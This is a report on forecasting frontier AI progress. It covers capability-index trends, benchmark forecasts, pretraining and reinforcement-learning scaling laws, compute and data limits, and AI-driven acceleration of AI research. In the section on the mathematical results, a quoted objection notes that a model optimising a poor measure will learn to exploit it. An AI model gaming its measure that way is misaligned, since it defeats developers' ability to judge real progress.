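Epoch AI also checked whether the results depended on which models it counted. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more converted the records into daily values, one of them to keep a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four. Epoch AI then left out data points to see whether a different curve would fit best.

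Progress had sped up on three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). Across these, the reasoning split did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several of the curves that keep speeding up did almost as well on individual measures. The study is therefore good evidence against a single constant rate of progress since 2023, but weak evidence for any particular alternative.

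The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models was also made in hindsight. Someone fitting curves to public scores in June 2024 would not have known to separate these two groups, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until that September. Epoch AI's tests show that the split describes the data well, but they don't show that a forecaster could have predicted the change. The "reasoning" label is also imprecise, because developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

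WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress in law, design or management may not have sped up as much.

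### Fourteen points a year instead of six

Epoch AI repeated the ECI analysis with data from September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line fitted to reasoning models also starts almost 5 points above the other line in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

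Extending the old line to September 2026 gives a score of about 145. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, a difference almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reasoning line, which Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June, predicted 165 for early September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. That prediction was close, but it covered only a short period, and small revisions to the index could account for a point or so either way. For 1 January 2027, the same line gives 170, with a range of 166 to 176.

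Epoch AI built these ranges by refitting the line to 500 versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around it. The ranges cover errors in the scores and ordinary variation between models, but they assume that the line continues, so they don't account for a change in how developers train their models. The upper limit for the non-reasoning line in mid-December 2024 is 139, but OpenAI's o1, released that week, scored 143.

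The ECI and the time horizon give similar growth rates. METR's horizon used to double for roughly every 5 points on the index, so ECI growth of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates aren't independent, because the 5-point figure comes from many of the same models.

It is less clear whether progress has sped up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. On the public index, the record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 18 points a year. If the calculation starts two months earlier, with GPT-5, the rate falls to 15 points a year, close to the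 existing trend. A few more record-setting models should make it clearer which rate is right.

### Predicting scores on particular benchmarks

A trend in a general index doesn't directly predict how well AI agents will do on a particular job. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict a benchmark score from public information. Two fitted an S-shaped curve directly to the score, against either training compute or release date. The other four first used compute or date to predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then used that ability to predict the score with an S-shaped curve.

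One measure of general ability was a model's chess-style rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, about 80% in earlier research.

Pimpale and colleagues tried all six methods on 38 past models and six benchmarks, again fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

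| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the best starting point, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. It works only for frontier models, though, because a small model released today may be much weaker than a large one from last year. Across all 38 models, date was the worst single predictor of scores. PC-1 had the smallest errors, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate it, so Pimpale and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings for their forecasts.

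"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" gives two forecasts for January 2026. The low forecast assumes a simple scaffold with a few tools, and the high one assumes the best published scaffold. The choice of scaffold already made a large difference in early 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best one.

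| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | – |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the human experts. The forecast score reached that level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That range of almost eight years reflects the uncertainty in the forecast, but it is too wide to help much with planning.

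SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of the three to check, because most leading developers were still reporting scores on it in January 2026. The best score at that time was about 81%, from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5. The high forecast was about 6 points too high, which is within the method's typical error. On the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal scaffold, the same model scored about 74%, so the low forecast was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, but that is unlikely to explain such a large error.

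The forecasts implied that a better scaffold would still add 33 points, but it added about 7. By then, developers had trained models to work as agents, so a model could do much of what an elaborate scaffold used to do for it. A forecast based on older models and a fixed scaffold could not account for this. According to Apollo Research's summary of the paper (2025), some of the authors thought their estimates were too conservative because the method ignored recent gains from inference compute, but this proved true only of the low forecast.

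The high forecast may have overshot partly because the S-shaped curve assumed that scores could reach 100%. If some tasks are broken, scores level off below that. Tests on past models had also given little warning of either error. Some covered periods as short as two months, while the forecasts were for almost a year ahead.

### How little data the trends rest on

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates partly because developers had stopped publishing their training compute. To see how serious this problem is, Costa checked public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Training compute was available for 43 of them, a METR time horizon for 26, and both for only seven.

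The two groups barely overlap because METR's horizons in this record are all for closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. Training compute estimates were available for all 35 open-weight models but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed models from 2026. A chart of horizon against compute would therefore have seven points, mostly from an earlier period. A forecaster can draw a line through them, but can't tell whether horizons grew because of compute, better algorithms or more inference. Plotting horizons against dates avoids the missing data, but extending that trend assumes that all these causes together will keep raising horizons at the same pace.

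Much of the evidence also comes from METR's time-horizon work, which produced 52 of the 71 measurements (73%) in Costa's record. Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally important sources. The 52 results come from one set of tasks, so a flaw common to those tasks would affect all of them. The percentage depends on what Costa included. A record built around Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks would be much less concentrated. For long tasks, though, forecasters depend heavily on METR.

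Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new task suites, to estimate how much the January change of tasks stretched the scale. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that rate, a 16-fold rise on the old suite becomes a 28-fold rise on the new one for the same models. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% difference between two suites would take about 31 models tested on both.

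Costa therefore wants forecasters to state the exact target, the test version, the scaffold and inference budget, the data behind the trend, how independent the sources are, and how they will score the result. For example, the 37-hour forecast for November 2026 referred to METR's January suite, which can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. To score that forecast properly, METR would have to test enough of the same models on both the January and November suites to convert hours on one into hours on the other.

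## Judging how far current methods will scale

To judge whether a trend will continue, forecasters need to know what produced the past gains, how much more of it developers can get, and how much improvement the extra amount will bring. Researchers can answer these questions best for pretraining, because they have formulas called scaling laws.

### What the loss formula predicts

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising *e* to the loss gives the model's perplexity. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of *e*<sup>1.94</sup> ≈ 7, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

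The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). Its authors trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted this formula to the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*N* is the model's number of parameters, which are mostly weights, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training data. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

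Multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies *N*<sup>*α*</sup> by 10<sup>0.34</sup> ≈ 2.2, so the second term is divided by about 2.2. The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to two hypothetical larger versions of Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
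| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 10 times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.89 |
| 10 times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

The factor of 2.2 applies to a small part of the loss, so using ten times as many parameters lowers Chinchilla's total loss by only about 2%. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so training the model in the last row would take 100 times as much compute as Chinchilla did. That would halve the part of the loss that developers can still remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again would take roughly 100 times more compute still.

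Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, but Chinchilla performed better because it had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training data. An earlier scaling law, from 2020, had favoured much larger models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that law was biased because it relied on the early part of training runs instead of finished ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that following the Chinchilla scaling law instead cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for one the size of Google's PaLM. A scaling law that fits its own data well can therefore still lead developers to waste compute on larger models.

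The 2022 law has held up better. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula and found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main advice, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, held even when different ways of counting the models' parameters disagreed by up to 15%. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

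### From lower loss to new abilities

The formula predicts a model's loss, but buyers care about which tasks the model can do, and the formula doesn't predict that. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text in a standard collection, and it averaged 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

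In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models had but small models lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how the tests were scored. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with scale from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Counting only fully correct sums can therefore make steady progress on individual digits look like a sudden new ability.

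The jump matters in practice, because an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, but a forecaster who had tracked the digits could have predicted it. This is why researchers now often predict a smooth measure first and then convert it into a task score, as Pimpale and colleagues did. This approach works fairly well until developers change how they train models.

Reinforcement learning was the biggest such change, and its effects barely appear in the loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent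 research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But when he compares it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the two measures give conflicting results for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, yet o3 scored 12 points higher. Much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A 2024 forecast of capabilities based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress that followed.

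### Returns to reinforcement learning

Forecasters therefore need a second scaling law, for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling and *C* is the compute spent so far. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. (*A* and *B* have different meanings in the loss formula.) If a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1, the model reaches 40% at *C*<sub>mid</sub>. It reaches 52% at four times that compute, 57.6% at sixteen times and 59.4% at sixty-four times.

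The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They tested the model on problems of the same kind that they had kept out of training, and a curve fitted to its performance in the first half of the run closely predicted its performance in the second half.

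The ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on the model, dataset and recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison by correcting small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. A training run that levels off shows a limit only for its particular combination of the three, and the developer may be able to change all of them.

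It can also be hard to tell whether a run has a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with one that has no ceiling, on which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the range they were fitted to. When the researchers continued training to almost twice the original compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. The increase in compute was also small compared with the thousandfold increases in dispute.

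The best-known estimate for frontier models comes from Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used two charts OpenAI published with o1, which showed the model's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rising with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score about half as much, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000 times.

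The returns are poor partly because reinforcement learning gives a model little information to learn from. In pretraining, a model gets a training signal from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and get a signal only about whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

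### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Ord argues that progress sped up despite such poor returns because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing, so developers could multiply it many times while adding little to the total cost of training. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 100 and increases reinforcement learning tenfold in each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
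|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Each row buys roughly the same gain in capability, but the last row costs about a thousand times as much as the second. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before cheap gains ended. By this estimate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning, which isn't possible in the foreseeable future.

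Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the returns to inference are often better, but considers the evidence for Ord's factor of 10,000 thin. OpenAI's charts have few points, and one version had no numbers on the compute axis. Training recipes have probably also improved since o1 and o3. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, and doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100. The experiments show that the factor depends on the training recipe, but they were much smaller than frontier training runs, so they don't show that such a change has happened at OpenAI or Anthropic.

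Ord's argument also assumed that developers had little left to gain from pretraining. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord wrote that the growth of pretraining compute had "stalled out". OpenAI's data now suggest that the stall was temporary. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

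Pretraining may not keep improving this quickly. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. If the company was using up a backlog, the drop in loss would be real, but its rate would be a poor guide to 2027. If the loss is still falling at 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, the backlog explanation will look much weaker.

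Between December 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose at about 15 points a year, close to the existing trend, so capabilities haven't risen seven times as fast either. One possible reason is that loss and capability had already diverged in Kaplan's figures. OpenAI also measures its loss on its own code, which may have become easier to predict for reasons that don't improve performance much on other tasks.

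If pretraining grows again, developers can also do more reinforcement learning before it takes up most of the budget. With pretraining at 1,000 instead of 100, the expensive rows of the table start one step later. But the total cost is also ten times as large, so the dispute becomes about how much developers can spend.

Ord's forecast has not yet been tested. In February 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he expected appreciable slowing only from 2027 onwards. The rapid gains that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November therefore do not count against his forecast, though they do count against predictions of a slowdown during 2026.

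### Paying for more inference

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from making long reasoning useful. Ord compared an ordinary Claude model with a reasoning version and found that most of the improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Unlike training, which the developer pays for once, those extra tokens add to the cost of every task.

Epoch AI replies that this cost falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost had still fallen to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 100 times the usual budget today would fit within the usual budget in two to three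 years. The true decline may be slower, because distilled models, which learn by imitating larger ones, often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

How far current methods will scale also depends on how much models gain from extra inference. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes two cases for a model that almost never used more than 100,000 tokens per problem during training. In the first, the model gains nothing from a budget of a million tokens, and Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 were like this. In the second, the model keeps improving, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. To measure how well a model does this, a researcher extends the curve of its scores at shorter budgets and compares its actual gain with the predicted one. If a model scores 60% at 100,000 tokens and 70% at a million, but the curve predicts 80% at a million, the slope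 is 0.5 because the model made half the predicted gain.

Tillman thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. It should be easiest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can detect partial progress. If so, a forecaster who tests models on ordinary budgets could correctly estimate what most customers get but greatly underestimate what a developer can achieve on a problem it cares about.

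### How far the inputs can grow

If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 2025, they will use about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> in 2030. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that electricity would be the tightest limit and would allow a run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by then. If that estimate is still roughly right, the trend can continue almost until 2030.

In August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected AI capital spending to exceed $10 trillion by 2030. About a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors will fund this spending only if revenue keeps growing, so a disappointing year of sales could slow the growth of compute long before chips or electricity run out.

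Data may run short sooner. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations needs about 18 trillion tokens. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, data must grow about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. At this rate, a single run would need all of it by about 2029.

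Developers can reuse text, train on images and video, or have models write new material. There is some evidence that simply counting data understates the importance of its quality. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from better filtering and better synthetic text. The study was small by industry standards, costing at most around $100,000 in computing, and private datasets may differ.

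Better algorithms are the remaining input. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year while compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year after 2030, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold. Progress would then continue at a little over half its former speed, assuming capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

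That is probably too optimistic, because the two inputs aren't independent. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new design saves 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> calculations but makes training four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If compute stopped growing, some of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too. So a long slowdown after 2030 is quite likely unless something other than spending drives progress, and the main candidate is AI that speeds up its own development.

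### The case for more of the same

People who think current methods will suffice point out that others have often underestimated these methods. Forecasters in one 2021 exercise expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. In late 2024, when gains from larger models seemed to be shrinking, reasoning models arrived and progress sped up. Each time, developers built on the same general method of training a large neural network on more data and more tasks.

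Dwarkesh Patel, among others, also argues that advances in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for writing, images and much else. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel adds that GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3, even though nobody trained it separately for each task.

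The argument is a better reason not to assume that progress will stall than to expect human-level performance at everything, because "the same general method" can cover many different techniques. For a forecaster, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a new idea in 2024, because extending the old trend would not have predicted it. If "current methods" includes whatever developers think of next, no evidence could show that current methods are insufficient.

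### The case that something is missing

Several prominent researchers have argued that some essential ability is absent, though they don't agree on which one.

- Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, and that training on text won't produce a good one. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.
- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate people and don't learn from what happens when they act. On this view, they can't learn on the job as an animal or an employee does.
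- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that progress would again depend on research ideas as well as scale.
- François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A model that scores well after practising millions of similar problems hasn't shown much of it.
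- Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and that developers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols.

All these statements predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and some of the five may have changed their minds. Sutton and Sutskever think a future neural network could have the missing ability, so they could be right about today's models and still see the problem solved in a few years. Marcus's position implies that solving it would take a more fundamental change in how developers build AI.

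Chollet's argument has been tested most clearly. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games and so comes close to the test his definition requires. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard scaffold, which is strong evidence against the claim that systems of this kind can't work out new rules. But in July, Epoch AI tested models older than Astra on its board game and found no improvement with practice. The difference could be due to rapid progress. The two tests could also measure different abilities, since working out a simple game in one sitting is easier than building expertise over dozens of long games.

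### What the mathematical results show

The strongest new evidence comes from mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how quickly models improved. In 2023, they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026, models were solving open problems that few people had tried. In about October, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By then, AI had produced hundreds of other important results.

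This solution makes it very hard to argue that language models only repeat or rearrange what people have written. Mathematicians had tried for decades to solve the problem without success, so the answer wasn't in the training data. One could still call the solution a recombination of known ideas, but that description also fits much human research.

The results are weaker evidence about learning on the job or acting in the physical world. Mathematics is a nearly ideal subject for current methods, because a proof is either right or wrong, the relevant knowledge is in writing, and a model can work for as long as necessary without dealing with anyone. Ord adds that mathematicians also choose questions and invent new fields, and he sees very little evidence that AI can do this. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Solving problems well evidently requires less of the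 missing ability than many people had assumed.

Patel changed his mind about AI largely because of these results. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had spent more than a year arguing that models' inability to learn on the job made them much less useful, and he still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything.

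He now thinks this matters less because AI research resembles mathematics. Developers care whether a new training method works, and they can often check that automatically. AI could therefore become excellent at AI research while it is still poor at most jobs, and then work out for itself how to gain the abilities it lacks. He changed his mind for this reason, and has not conceded that current methods are enough.

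Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A model that optimises a poor measure will learn to exploit it. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, starting with loss on text that a model hasn't seen. But Kaplan's figures show that loss can miss a lot, since a researcher who judged models by it alone would have preferred GPT-4.5 to o3. Patel also suggests measuring how fast a model masters a new video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These tests are closer to what people mean by general intelligence, but they take much longer to run and give a model far fewer chances to learn.

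### Whether the gains spread

If progress on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics, spreads to other work, then recent gains in mathematics suggest what to expect elsewhere. Otherwise, developers will have to find a way to check each kind of work separately, which may not be possible for some kinds.

Researchers can't easily tell from frontier models whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others, because developers train these models on many kinds at once. When a model improves at both mathematics and legal writing, the mathematics training may have improved its legal writing, or the developer may have added legal tasks. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by training two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and testing them on other subjects. Both improved at mathematics. On other subjects, their scores rose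 on some tasks and fell on others, and on many tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training made it better at coding, but not at every task.

The researchers also compared the strategies Qwen used to solve problems before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Training made some strategies more common and others rarer, which helps on new tasks that call for the favoured strategies but hurts on other tasks. Yet about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. On a planning task, training in mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

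These models have 12 to 14 billion parameters and had little training by frontier standards, so larger ones may transfer skills better. Still, the experiment is good evidence that transfer isn't automatic. Results from frontier models are consistent with this, since they improved on METR's tests of judgement within a year, but much less than in mathematics. As Patel remarks, GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

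The most likely explanation is that general ability is rising in every field, with a large extra gain on tasks whose results can be checked. If so, a forecaster could use the trend in mathematics as an upper limit for other fields. Progress could lag by years on work that takes months to judge.

### Limits in deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything above and still expect slow change. They think the pace depends on how quickly organisations can put AI to use, which in turn depends on regulation, liability, habits and trust. Even if a model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a hospital would not let it treat patients on that basis. The finding that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases fits their argument, because the obstacles lay outside the part of the work that AI had sped up.

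Their argument is about AI's effects, so evidence of rising capability can't refute it. The argument is weakest for AI companies, which are probably the workplaces that AI would transform fastest. A developer can give its own models access to its code and computers without waiting for a regulator or a customer, and its staff are unusually willing to change how they work.

### Results that would count against each position

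Each view makes predictions that the next two or three years could contradict.

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| More scale is enough | Training compute keeps growing fivefold a year through 2028, but the Epoch Capabilities Index gains fewer than 8 points a year, about half its recent rate |
| Cheap gains from reinforcement learning are ending | Time horizons on a fixed set of tasks still double every four months in 2028, with no large rise in the cost of training or of each task |
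| Models can't learn on the job | A model improves from beginner to expert at an unfamiliar, complex game or job through its own experience, without new training by its developer |
| Skills don't spread from checkable tasks | A large model trained only on mathematics and code improves about as much at management or editing as one that also trains on those subjects |
| Deployment is the main limit | Output in ordinary companies rises within a year or two of each gain in capability, even in heavily regulated fields |

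Some evidence will arrive sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and expected superintelligence as early as 2027. Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, put the same chance at about 20%. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that would be only modest evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, which also allows for 2028.

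Erdil's predictions for 2027 may be more informative. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Steam has many thousands of games, including long and obscure ones, so a single system that could beat them all would almost certainly have to learn as it played. That is one of the abilities critics consider missing, and if Erdil is right, it could arrive more than a decade before he expects AI to automate all work.

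## Forecasting when AI speeds up AI research

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are more than a decade apart, at least partly because the two forecasters disagree about what will happen once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Extending past trends can't settle the disagreement, since human researchers produced most of the progress behind those trends.

### A loop with three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes AI research by AI as a feedback loop:

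1. Better models do more of the work, so a company has more research labour.
2. More labour raises total research effort, which also depends on the compute available for experiments.
3. More effort produces better models, and the loop starts again.

If the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is strong enough, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even with a fixed amount of compute, until AI far exceeds human ability. Researchers usually call this an intelligence explosion.

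A small difference at one stage can decide whether that happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that each 10-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) triples research labour and so raises total effort 1.7-fold. If each gain needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the tenth gain takes about a quarter as long as the first, but if each needs twice as much, the tenth takes more than three and a half times as long.

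### Labour uplift and research acceleration

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work that researchers get done. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI progress itself runs faster than before, and it can be much smaller. A simple model of the second stage shows why:

research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling labour alone multiplies output by √3, or about 1.7, and doubling output takes four times the labour. Researchers who write code three times as fast still share the same chips to test it.

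Better models also come from more training compute, not only from research. Forecasters often measure progress in "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with more training compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which compute would have had to increase for the older model's algorithms to match the newer model, with about three months to adapt. AI researchers can improve the algorithms, but training compute grows only as fast as the company can get chips.

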